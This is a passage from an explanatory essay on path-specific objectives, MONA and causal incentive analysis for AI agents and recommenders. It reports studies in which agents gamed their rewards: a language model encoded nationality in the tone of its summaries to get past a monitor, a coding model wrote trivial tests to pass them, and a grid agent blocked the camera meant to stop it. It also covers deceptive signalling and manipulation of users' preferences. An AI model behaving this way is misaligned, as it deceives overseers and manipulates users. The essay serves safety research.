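3. Estimate how Z would develop under that default.
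4. Score each action the agent might take by the utility it would produce if Z took those estimated values, and train the agent to maximize this score.

If a is the candidate action, ā the default and π the policy the agent expects to follow later, the score is U_{π, Z_ā, a}. The subscript Z_ā is a nested counterfactual, the delicate state as it would have been under the default. The agent can still earn reward by changing S. Its action may also change Z in the real world, directly or through S, but the score uses imputed values of Z that stay the same whatever the agent does. The diagram for this objective has no directed path from the action to Z, so the agent has no control incentive on Z.

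Experiments alone generally can't measure these effects over several time steps, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. There are three main ways to estimate Z. Suppose a user now has a 40% chance of clicking on a cycling post and a steady 45% chance of clicking on a news post, and the recommender is choosing which of the two to show next month.

| Method | How it sets Z | Chance of a click on cycling | Choice for next month |
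|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulates a default policy the designer trusts | 50% | Cycling |
| State baseline | Applies a rule for how Z usually changes | 44% | News |
| Fixed state | Keeps Z at its present value | 40% | News |
| Ordinary training | Lets the agent's own policy change Z | 80% | Cycling |

With ordinary training, the recommender can raise the chance to 80% by filling the feed with cycling posts this month. Under any of the three baselines, doing so would not change next month's score. The baselines differ in how well they track changes that would have happened anyway. If the user would have become keener on cycling because spring was coming, in this example only the policy baseline captures enough of that change for the recommender to choose the right post.

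Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. The state baseline requires only knowledge of how Z tends to change, and the fixed state suits variables that change little. Whatever the method, the estimate of Z must not depend on anything the current action affects, because this would restore the incentive. The usual proofs that training converges also require that the estimate not depend on the policy the agent is currently learning. Taylor and Olah's rule violates this condition because the AI's own policy determines the chance of a button press.

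### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes too much time and earns a reward of only 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing in it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short way.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a reward of 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is the delicate state and the baseline is a fixed state, so it evaluates barging as if the person would still be on the path afterward. The short way would then achieve nothing, so the plan scores 0 and the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1.

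If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent uses "river" as the person's current position. The short way then scores 10, so the agent takes it. Farquhar and colleagues tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time and so occasionally barged by accident. After doing so, it took the short way, and its average reward rose to 1.43.

To compare the agents by what the designer wanted, the researchers subtracted 11 for each barging. The ordinary agent then scored −1, the path-specific agent 1 and the error-prone version 0.9. In such a simple world, a designer could put this penalty in the reward, but it wouldn't cover frightening the person into jumping, whereas the path-specific objective covers any method that works by changing the person's position. The designer has to list the delicate variables instead of the harmful actions. That list is probably shorter, but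 an agent that could tear down a neighbor's fence to make another shortcut would still have a reason to do so.

The objective also removes incentives for harmless influence, such as asking the person to step aside. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found that this can make the method useless for some tasks. They tested it on two small games in which one player sends a signal to another.

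In the game where path-specific training worked, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only this choice wants to attack a weak signaller but not a strong one. The signaller earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Ordinary training teaches a weak signaller to defend, because defending makes it look strong and earns 2 points, while retreating earns only 1. Path-specific training removes the arrow from the signaller's choice to the opponent's decision. The choice then affects only the 1 point for the suitable action, so the signaller learns to retreat when weak.

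In the other game, the signaller knows a number and its partner bets on what the number is. The signaller usually earns its reward when the partner bets correctly, but in a tenth of rounds it could earn more by misleading the partner. All of its reward depends on the partner's bet, so when training removes the path through that bet, every policy scores the same and the signaller learns nothing.

Sahbane and colleagues had more success with *shielding*, which checks each new policy and rejects those that deceive. The shielded signaller learned the best honest policy in both games. Shielding distinguishes honest from dishonest influence, but it requires a working definition of deception and a safe starting policy. Their version also checks every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

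### Why drift continued without an incentive

A path-specific objective removes the incentive to influence the delicate state, but the agent can still change that state as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only if the state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling. In their example from computer security, having to type out a command such as "Delete my_repo" prevents accidents but wouldn't stop an attacker, while a secret password would help with both. Path-specific objectives suit systems that are robust to accidents but not to deliberate attack.

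A recommender simulation from earlier work by David Krueger and colleagues shows what happens without stability. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and neural networks learn to choose articles that users will click on. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever kind of article they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This selection favors networks whose users have become predictable, which creates an incentive to change users' preferences.

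Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they considered it fine for a site to earn loyalty through good service. They used imputed preferences to recalculate the selection scores. The fixed-state version used the users' original preferences. The policy baseline simulated preferences under random recommendations, and the state baseline assumed that each user came to like their favorite topic slightly more at every step.

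In runs of 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

The remaining drift arose because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw, and an accurate recommender showed them the same topics repeatedly. The link between accuracy and drift was clearest with context swapping, another method in the experiment, which periodically moves networks to different groups of users so that no network can benefit from the changes it causes. Context swapping slowed learning at first, and preferences drifted less, but later it made the networks more accurate and preferences drifted more.

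Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines a separate concept for such side effects, the *impact incentive*. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. The graphical test is met whenever the variable and the utility both lie downstream of the decision, even if no path leads from the variable to the utility. Rewarding predicted clicks removes the path from opinions to utility, but posts still affect both opinions and the score, so an impact incentive remains possible.

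Suppose an inflammatory post has a 52% chance of a click from a user with default opinions, and a calm post has a 50% chance. The inflammatory post would also change the user's opinions in a way that increases later clicks. The path-specific recommender doesn't count these later clicks, but it still chooses the inflammatory post because that post has the higher initial chance of a click. If that chance were 48%, the ordinary recommender might still choose the inflammatory post for the later clicks, while the path-specific one would choose the calm post. The block changes the choice only when the recommender would otherwise choose the harmful option because of its effect on the delicate state.

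The simulation doesn't show how far real users would drift, because its designers assumed that people grow to like what they see, but it shows that a designer has to investigate stability separately. One counterexample can disprove stability, but Farquhar and colleagues consider it hard to prove, since a manipulable state is by definition unstable under some behavior. They think stability may be a reasonable assumption for reward software that can be isolated, and for political preferences that already withstand competing pressures. The latter assumption seems less safe when a recommender supplies much of what a person reads.

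### Earlier proposals that use the same method

Researchers had already proposed several ways to stop agents from tampering with their rewards or manipulating users. Farquhar and colleagues show that many of these amount to choosing a delicate state and a baseline for it.

| Proposal | Delicate state | What determines its imputed value |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Olah's rule | Any chosen variable | A separate draw from the agent's own policy |
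| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that produces rewards | A separate draw from the agent's own policy |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward function | A default policy |
| Frozen preference model | Users' preferences | Their value before the agent acts |
| Current-reward-function optimization | The reward function | Its present value |
| Context swapping | The agent's surroundings | Other agents in a fixed pool |

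Context swapping fits least well because it returns each agent to the same surroundings every few steps, which weakens the incentive without removing it. Every proposal in the table also relies on the stability of its delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues say the earlier work had not acknowledged this reliance.

### Cutting every path through the future

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to agents built on language models. It addresses reward hacking that takes several steps, such as when an agent weakens a test and then passes it. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the agent's incentive to control any later state or reward, so the designer doesn't have to pick out a delicate variable.

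Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its immediate reward plus the expected rewards from all later steps. MONA trains it to maximize

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and r_A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn long-term plans, but only those whose individual steps look promising to the overseer. The graphical test finds control incentives on the current state, reward and approval, and none on later states or rewards.

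One of the three experiments closely resembles the lending problem. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the correct decision matches nationality every time but the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model can score higher by covertly conveying nationality in the rewritten text.

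With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described the English applicant's finances more negatively than the Welsh applicant's. When the researchers changed only the nationality label, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model received the same rewards at each step, but training didn't credit the rewriting step with the reward for the later decision. It scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the label made no difference.

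One run suggests that the monitor didn't cause the model to reroute nationality into a hidden code. In that run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the monitor's sign, so it *rewarded* mentions of nationality. The model still didn't mention it and still encoded it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The other two experiments had similar results. In a programming task, the model wrote tests and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but very simple tests, which raised its measured reward and lowered its score on better tests it hadn't seen. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. In a grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but can earn more reward by first blocking the camera that would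 end the episode. An agent that optimized over enough steps learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

The protection depends on where approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The trained model again learned to encode nationality, and the frozen copy used it. Approval has to reflect whether a step *seems* good to the overseer in advance, because basing it on measured results reopens the path through them. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines the cases in between, motivated by the concern that MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

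MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. A MONA agent also has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good, since approval is part of its reward. Designers can make each step small enough to evaluate, but this limits what the agent can discover. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that a MONA agent would have found AlphaGo's move 37, because human experts didn't see its value until after the game. They did not recommend the method for early 2025 systems, and considered it more useful for future agents whose plans people can't reliably judge.

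## When a correlated variable stands in for the one cut out

A path-specific objective scores an action as if a delicate variable had not changed, so someone has to estimate what would happen in that case, usually with a model trained on what did happen. If the delicate variable always changed together with another variable, the data can't show which one mattered, and the model may rely on the wrong one. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) mentions this risk when proposing to reward a recommender for predicted clicks, warning that removing an incentive to control one variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) builds a full objection around such a proxy.

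### The mace and the sword

In one example, a mobile game chooses each new player's first opponent and earns money when players buy weapons. Under a scheme taken from a patent, the game matches a beginner against a much better player who has an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, decides the weapon made the difference, and buys it.

Suppose a longsword costs 5 and the "Flaming Poisoning Raging Mace Of Doom" costs 20. They are equally effective, and new players know this. A player who loses to a longsword still thinks the weapons are equally good and buys the cheaper longsword. A player who loses to the mace starts to think it is better and buys it. An algorithm that maximizes spending will therefore always choose the opponent with the mace.

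The designer doesn't want the game to change players' rankings, so the algorithm now has to predict what each player would spend if their ranking had stayed the same, all else being equal. But the match also changes players' skill with weapons. They learn a weapon by seeing an expert use it, so players who lose to an expert with a mace also learn how to use one.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Player's skill | Actual spending | Prediction from ranking | Prediction from skill |
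|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Original | Sword | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mace | Favors mace | Mace | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mace | Original | Mace | Never observed | 5 | 20 |

Both predictors are correct for every player in the data. They differ only on the last row, which the new objective uses. If the predictor relies on ranking, the mace scores 5, no better than the longsword, and the block works. If it relies on skill, the mace still scores 20, and the algorithm chooses it as it did before the block.

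A predictor can also rely on both. Let R be 1 if the player's ranking favors the mace and 0 if not, and let K be 1 if the player has mace skill and 0 if not. The model

spending = 5 + 15wR + 15(1 − w)K

then fits the data for any w. Setting R to 0 for a player with mace skill gives a prediction of 20 − 15w. Ridge regression, which splits the weight evenly between two equally informative features, would make w about 0.5 and the prediction about 12.5. The block would then cut the mace's advantage in half, from 15 to 7.5, without changing the algorithm's choice. Armstrong and Gorman expect this to be common. They argue that restoring the original ranking may weaken the correlation between manipulative actions and high predicted spending, but that there is generally no reason to expect it to disappear.

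Commercial pressure could introduce rerouting. If the company tried several predictors that fit the data equally well and kept the one that earned the most money, it would keep one that chooses the mace.

In another version of the example, the expensive weapon is a flashy sword. Players now learn the same sword skills from either opponent, so skill can't explain why some spend 20 and others 5. The predictor therefore has to use the ranking. When the designer fixes the ranking at its original value, both opponents score 5. This removes the algorithm's incentive to choose the flashy sword but gives it no incentive to avoid it.

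The sword version works only if the predictor can't use the opponent's weapon as an input, because that weapon perfectly reveals the player's new ranking. Armstrong and Gorman's graph excludes this by letting the match affect purchases only through ranking and skill. The researcher Koen Holtman criticized this omission in the comments.

Holtman also couldn't tell whether the example was meant to show the game maximizing purchases or manipulating rankings. This matters for judging the skill-based predictor. If players buy the mace because they overrate it, someone with mace skill and the original ranking would spend 5, so the prediction of 20 is an error that better data could correct. If they buy it because they have learned to use it, 20 is correct, and the effect is passing through a channel the designer left open. The designer would then have to decide whether it is acceptable to teach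 people to use a weapon in order to sell it to them.

### What rare cases can show

Larger datasets may contain a few players with the missing combination. If 1 in 1,000 players who face the mace learn to use it but keep their original ranking, 10,000 such players will include about 10 of them. A predictor based on skill could be wrong about all 10 and still be right about 99.9% of players, so ordinary training would do little to correct it. The designer could give the 10 players more weight, but their data would still give only a rough estimate. If half of them spent 5 and half spent 20, the standard error of their average spending would be about 2.4.

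These players may also be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are, and so never changes the ranking, but buys the mace because it looks good. If one of the 10 players is such an artist and the other nine spend 5 each, the average across all 10 is 6.5. That is more than the 5 the algorithm predicts for the longsword, so this one artist would cause the algorithm to match every new player against the mace.

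In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, Armstrong (2021) attributes this kind of problem to *conditioning* on the original ranking, which means looking at cases where the ranking happened to stay the same. He compares it to a trial in which a journalist blurts out that the defendant took part in a brawl, and the judge tells the jury to assume that he didn't. A juror who does so but still remembers the remark has to explain why the journalist made it. A conspiracy to frame the defendant would explain it, and would also suggest that he is innocent. The judge presumably wanted the jury to imagine a trial in which nobody had made the remark.

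Intervening doesn't help this juror, who still has to explain the remark. It could help in the game, because resetting an ordinary player's ranking doesn't turn that player into an artist. The designer could choose players at random after they lose to the mace and show them proof that the weapons are equally good. Their purchases would fill in the missing row with data from typical players, provided the message restored their ranking and changed nothing else that affects what they buy.

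Sometimes a designer can instead collect data in which the proxy doesn't vary. Holtman describes a recommender that shows up to five posts in a row and stops when the user doesn't click. The user has a 50% chance of clicking each cat post and a 40% chance of clicking the first panda post, but clicking that one makes them so fond of pandas that they click every later one. Showing only pandas therefore gets 2 clicks on average, while showing only cats gets 0.97. If the recommender ignores the change in the user's opinion, it predicts only 0.66 clicks for pandas, so it shows cats.

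This could fail if the click model's inputs also include the user's viewing history. The model could then learn that people who have just clicked on a panda post always click on the next one, and use that history as a proxy for their opinion. Carey and colleagues suggested training the model on users who each saw only one post, and so had no history to serve as a proxy. Holtman thought this would work but would leave much less training data and could make the recommendations much worse.

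Carey points out that no one can directly observe the clicks a user would have made if their opinions had not changed. He cites work by Carroll and colleagues that infers these clicks from gradual shifts in behavior over long periods of use. This inference also requires assumptions about how opinions affect behavior, so it still depends on causal knowledge.

### Influence without a control incentive

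One of the researchers behind the incentive framework replied to Armstrong and Gorman that the lack of a control incentive had never ruled out influence. An agent may still change a variable as a side effect, especially if the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. The concept covers only whether controlling the variable can be a subgoal. To make this clearer, Everitt and colleagues renamed it "instrumental control incentive" in their 2021 paper and stated that it doesn't cover side effects.

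Armstrong answered that the problem was "more dangerous than that", because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. The researcher agreed that there might be "interesting subtleties".

The reply is right about the mathematics. When the algorithm's score depends on skill and the original ranking, no path runs from the choice of opponent through the new ranking to the score. The graphical test therefore correctly rules out a control incentive on the new ranking and allows one on skill. But the designer wanted the game to stop manipulating players' rankings, and the test can't establish that it will.

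Carey's later concept of an impact incentive does identify the failure. It requires every optimal policy to move the variable away from its baseline, which here is an opponent with a longsword. If the predictor relies on skill, the mace is the only optimal choice, and it changes the ranking, so there is an impact incentive. In the sword version with the block in place, the two opponents tie, so one of the optimal choices leaves the ranking unchanged and there is no impact incentive.

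In Armstrong's argument, the changed ranking is more than a side effect of the algorithm's choice. A recommender would favor the inflammatory post, with its 52% initial chance of a click, even if the post had no effect on anyone's opinions. But if players buy the mace because they overrate it, the algorithm's choice of the mace depends on whether the manipulation works, just as a deliberate manipulator's would. If losing to the mace no longer changed players' ranking, they would spend only 5, a retrained predictor would learn this, and the algorithm would no longer have a reason to choose the mace.

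Carey gives a related example, which he credits to Paul Christiano. A Q-learner is a program that learns to estimate the future reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. A diagram allows a control incentive on the future state of the environment if it treats the whole program as an agent seeking reward, but not if it treats only the final step as the agent, with the estimates as its utility. The program is the same in both cases, so its effects on the future may still be finely tuned to earning reward, even if the second diagram makes them look like side effects.

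The objection shows that a block can pass the formal test and still leave the manipulation unchanged, but not how often this happens. Armstrong and Gorman ran no experiments, and the outcome depends on which predictor a learning algorithm finds among those that fit the data.

### Using an event the agent can't influence

Armstrong and Gorman suggest basing the counterfactual on a random future event instead. Armstrong's earlier work on "value indifference" did this by having the agent act as if the event would turn out a certain way. Since the event is random and hasn't happened yet, it is independent of the agent's current decision, and nothing in the present can act as a proxy for it.

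Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) formalize this requirement in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. They call an event *unriggable* if, whatever has happened so far, its probability is the same under every policy the agent could follow.

A robot at a concert venue illustrates the problem. Half of the people who arrive are adults, and the robot's impression of whether someone is an adult is right two-thirds of the time. At the door, it can give each person a wristband that marks them as an adult, refuse them one, or ask for ID, which loses it 1 point. Human staff then check the ID of a random 1% of the people it didn't ask, correct any mistake, and deduct 1 point from the robot for each one. Later, the robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for each drink it serves to anyone else.

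The robot gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. When someone looks underage, giving them a wristband subtracts less than 0.01 points from its score in expected fines and adds almost one point in bar sales.

In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's solutions, drinks count only when human staff have checked the customer's ID. The robot gains 1 point if the customer had valid ID and loses 1 if not. Giving someone a wristband no longer raises the reward for serving them, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. A third of the people who look like adults are underage, so the robot still makes mistakes, but it has no incentive to make them deliberately.

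The random check also avoids the problem with the artist. The people whose ID the staff check are typical of everyone the robot didn't ask, while the players who keep their original ranking after losing to the mace may do so because they are unusual.

The check has to be independent of the robot's choices. If the staff checked people whose wristbands looked suspicious, the robot could influence who was checked. The lottery loophole in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* arose similarly, because the formula treated a button press as independent of the AI's action when the AI could still cause it.

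The event also can't be too rare. With a 1% check, the robot needs about a hundred times as many customers to get the same number of rewarded drinks. In a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), Christiano also warned that conditioning on extremely unlikely events can lead an agent to strange beliefs. An AI that has to assume a one-in-a-billion event has occurred might find it more plausible that its sensors are broken.

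The game's designer can't apply this method directly to players' rankings, because the rankings depend on the match. The designer would first have to find a random event that the algorithm can't influence, and then find a way to base the reward on that event without rewarding the algorithm for changing the rankings.

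## What a complete specification of the paths requires

In the weapon game, fixing players' rankings left the path through their skill open. Before calling a cut complete, a designer has to know that the graph includes every path from the decision to the outcome and that the cut closes them all. If some paths are legitimate, the designer also has to know how much of the effect travels along each one.

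### How many variables a cut needs

A *vertex cut* is a set of intermediate variables that includes at least one from every directed path between a decision and an outcome. Holding all of them fixed stops the decision from affecting the outcome. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the smallest vertex cut has as many variables as the largest set of paths, no two of which share an intermediate variable, has paths. If there are k such paths, fixing one variable can close at most one of them, so the cut needs at least k variables. The harder part of Menger's theorem is that k variables are always enough.

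Suppose a recommender's posts can provoke anger, fear or envy. Each emotion affects both how long the user stays on the site and what they believe, and both of these affect clicks. There are six paths from posts to clicks, but each passes through either time on the site or beliefs, so at most two paths can avoid sharing an intermediate variable. Holding time on the site and beliefs fixed cuts all six paths, while a designer who blocked the emotions instead would need to fix three variables.

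Fixing only beliefs would leave three paths open. This may still be worthwhile, just as covering only some shortcuts can be enough for a classifier. But if the recommender can move all its effort to the open paths, it may lose little of its original effect.

### Arrows missing from the graph

No vertex cut exists if an arrow runs straight from the decision to the outcome, because there is no variable in between to fix. The weapon game's graph has no direct arrow from the choice of opponent to purchases, but Koen Holtman objected that the game could match a player with someone who is sure to win and steal all their possessions. The player would then have to buy replacements, even if their ranking and skill hadn't changed.

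Because an arrow means only that an effect is possible, a cautious designer would include a direct arrow to represent all the routes nobody has identified. Holtman described how a designer could split variables off from that arrow one at a time, removing the algorithm's incentive to control each one. Each step would also make the algorithm worse at increasing purchases. Holtman suggested that a designer willing to go that far would find it easier to choose opponents with a random number generator.

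### A path through the training process

The missing path may run through the process that trains or selects a system. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with learners designed to ignore the future. Each learner repeatedly played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
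|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but takes 1 from the next. A learner that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The training algorithm gave no weight to future rewards, so the learners should have defected. In this test, the researchers wanted the learners to defect, because a learner that cooperates is giving up reward now for a higher reward in the next round.

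With ordinary training, the learners almost never cooperated. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trained 10, 100 or 1,000 learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated.

The rewards had not changed, and each learner's own training still ignored the future. But a learner's latest reward depends partly on its previous move, so the outer loop could favor learners that had cooperated. If all the learners cooperate and one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 in the first round and −0.5 in each round afterward, while the others keep earning 0, so the outer loop soon replaces it. A graph of a single learner would not include this path, which runs from a move through the next reward to the choice of which learners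 survive.

Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without an outer loop. They trained Q-learners, which estimate the reward from each action, to consider only the current reward. In 10 of 30 runs, the learners cooperated most of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly receives either 0, for cooperating twice in a row, or −0.5, for defecting twice in a row. Its current move is therefore a proxy for its previous one, so cooperating can look better than it is. The learners cooperated only from a particular starting point and otherwise always defected.

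Context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment, reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most cases. With 10 learners and replacement after every round, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The outer loop had a similar effect in the researchers' recommender simulation, which Farquhar and colleagues later reused. Selecting among 20 recommenders made them more accurate, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, the outer loop caused more change only when recommenders were more than 60% accurate. Below 60%, it caused less, so a test on a weak recommender could have missed the problem.

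Population-based training puts more pressure on learners than most ways of selecting models, because it copies their weights repeatedly within one run. A company that occasionally keeps whichever version earns the most would exert less pressure, but through the same kind of path. A complete graph therefore has to include whatever selects, tunes or retrains the system.

### The recanting witness

Even with a complete graph, a designer may be unable to calculate how much of an effect travels along a particular path. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, illustrate this with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. The relevant paths are:

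- AZT → pneumonia → survival
- AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival

Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if doctors prescribed antibiotics as though nobody had taken AZT. This blocks the second path but leaves the first open. The researcher then needs two facts about each patient: whether they would have pneumonia with AZT, because pneumonia affects survival directly, and whether they would have it without AZT, because that determines their antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a *recanting witness* because its value can differ between the two paths, like the story of a witness who recants.

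A simplified version of the counterexample in their proof shows why experiments can't provide both facts. Suppose trials find that a third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two-thirds get it with AZT. Either of these populations would produce that result:

| When patients get pneumonia | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only with AZT | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Only without AZT | 1/3 | 0 |
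| With or without AZT | 0 | 1/3 |
| Never | 0 | 1/3 |

We assume that patients die only if they have pneumonia and don't get antibiotics. If everyone takes AZT but doctors prescribe antibiotics as they would if nobody took it, the patients who die are those who get pneumonia only with AZT. These patients make up two-thirds of population 1 but one-third of population 2. No trial can tell the populations apart, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without AZT.

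In general, a recanting witness is a variable that the decision reaches by an open path and that has both an open path and a blocked path to the outcome. Avin and colleagues prove that experiments can't identify the path-specific effect if the graph contains such a variable. If it doesn't, and no hidden common causes link the variables, experiments can identify the effect. Farquhar and colleagues reverse this condition when they cite the theorem in their work on path-specific objectives, but *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states it as Avin and colleagues do. The reversal doesn't affect Farquhar and colleagues' conclusion that experiments generally can't measure these effects over several steps, because they find a recanting witness in their own graph.

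In the recommender example, the witness is loyalty. A post that makes a user more loyal leads to more visits and so more clicks, which count toward the objective. The extra visits also change the user's preferences, which the objective is supposed to exclude. To score the post, the designer has to combine the loyalty it would produce with the preferences the user would have developed at the default level of loyalty.

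Researchers can avoid the problem by blocking the first arrow instead of a later one. The AZT researcher could ask how the drug would affect survival if it had no effect on pneumonia. This closes both paths, so the researcher needs only one value of pneumonia for each patient. Avin and colleagues show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the starting variable. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a graph with four paths, two of which pass through a recanting witness. Researchers can't estimate the effects along those two paths separately without stronger assumptions, but they can estimate their sum. A designer can therefore measure what blocking both paths would remove, but generally not what blocking only one of them would.

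The stronger assumptions may sometimes be reasonable. In a linear model, AZT would change the severity of pneumonia by the same amount in every patient, so the researcher could calculate one value from the other. A simulator can run the same patient twice with the same random numbers, but the result depends on how its programmers related the two runs. Hidden common causes are a separate difficulty, and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops ways to estimate some path-specific effects despite them, using other variables as proxies.

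### Fair and unfair paths

Lenders and universities face a similar problem when they consider some effects of a protected attribute legitimate and others unfair. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) proposes labeling variables rather than judging every path separately, which would be tedious.

"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" defines two kinds of discrimination. The definition of the first starts by treating every path from the attribute A to a decision as suspect. A *resolving variable* is one that A influences in a way the designer accepts, and a decision exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if a directed path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive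 departments. After adjusting for department, their rate was slightly higher. If department choice is a resolving variable, the path through it is acceptable.

The other definition allows every path except those through variables the designer has labeled as proxies. In this narrower sense, a proxy is an effect of A that should not influence the decision, such as a person's name. A predictor exhibits *proxy discrimination* if intervening to change the proxy would change the distribution of its predictions.

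Suppose a lender has a proxy P and a financial score X, where

X = αA + 0.5P + noise.

Removing P from the inputs would not remove its influence, because X contains 0.5P. Kilbertus and colleagues instead keep P as an input and subtract its contribution from X. The result, X − 0.5P, equals αA + noise, so a predictor based on it doesn't change when someone intervenes on P. That predictor has no proxy discrimination, but A still affects it through the αA term.

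The right correction depends on which paths the lender accepts. In the table, α is 0.4, P = 0.6A + noise, and both A and P have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Paths the lender accepts | Predictor | What it contains | Covariance with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | X | 0.4A + 0.5P + noise | 0.70 |
| Only the one that avoids P | X − 0.5P | 0.4A + noise | 0.40 |
| Only the one through P | X − 0.4A | 0.5P + noise | 0.30 |
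| Neither | X − 0.4A − 0.5P | noise | 0 |

The last two predictors need A as an input, so a lender committed to unawareness can't use them. Without A, the lender's only principled way to remove the path that avoids P is to stop using X, which also discards any legitimate information in X.

The lender also has to estimate the 0.5 correctly. Regressing X on P alone gives 0.74, because A affects both. Subtracting 0.74P would make the prediction fall as P rises, which is proxy discrimination in the opposite direction. Regressing X on both A and P gives the right coefficients in this example, but only because the lender knows the graph.

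Data alone may not reveal which graph is correct. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro constructed two scenarios with the same joint distribution, which Kilbertus and colleagues reinterpret as causal graphs. The best predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination in one graph but not the other, and no test that uses only the joint distribution can distinguish them. Even if every directed path is closed, a decision may still be statistically dependent on A because the two share a common cause.

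Other researchers judge paths instead of labeling variables. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along disallowed paths and call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". For example, a path from gender through a fitness test to a hiring decision may be appropriate for construction work but not for accounting. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, consider a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had their protected attribute differed only along the unfair paths. They treat the path through department choice at Berkeley as fair. That would be harder to defend if some departments had discouraged women from applying, because the same path would carry the effect of that discouragement. In both approaches, someone has to classify the paths before the method can correct anything.

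The methods differ in what they do with that classification. Nabi and Shpitser look for the distribution closest to the data in which the unfair effect stays within chosen limits. According to Chiappa and Gillam, Nabi and Shpitser's predictions then average over every variable that A affects through an unfair path, which discards the applicant's own values for those variables. Chiappa and Gillam instead subtract only the unfair part of each value. For example, if the path that avoids P is unfair, they would replace an applicant's X with X − 0.4A, which still reflects the applicant's P and the individual variation in the noise term.

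Both methods still depend on whether the available data can identify the unfair effect. Nabi and Shpitser argue that when the data can't, the problem is "not solvable without more assumptions", and that it is better to admit failure than to apply an improper correction. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) examined Nabi and Shpitser's experiment on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census data, and one from a later paper by Chiappa, and found that neither met the conditions that would guarantee identifiability.

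### Objectives that leave something out

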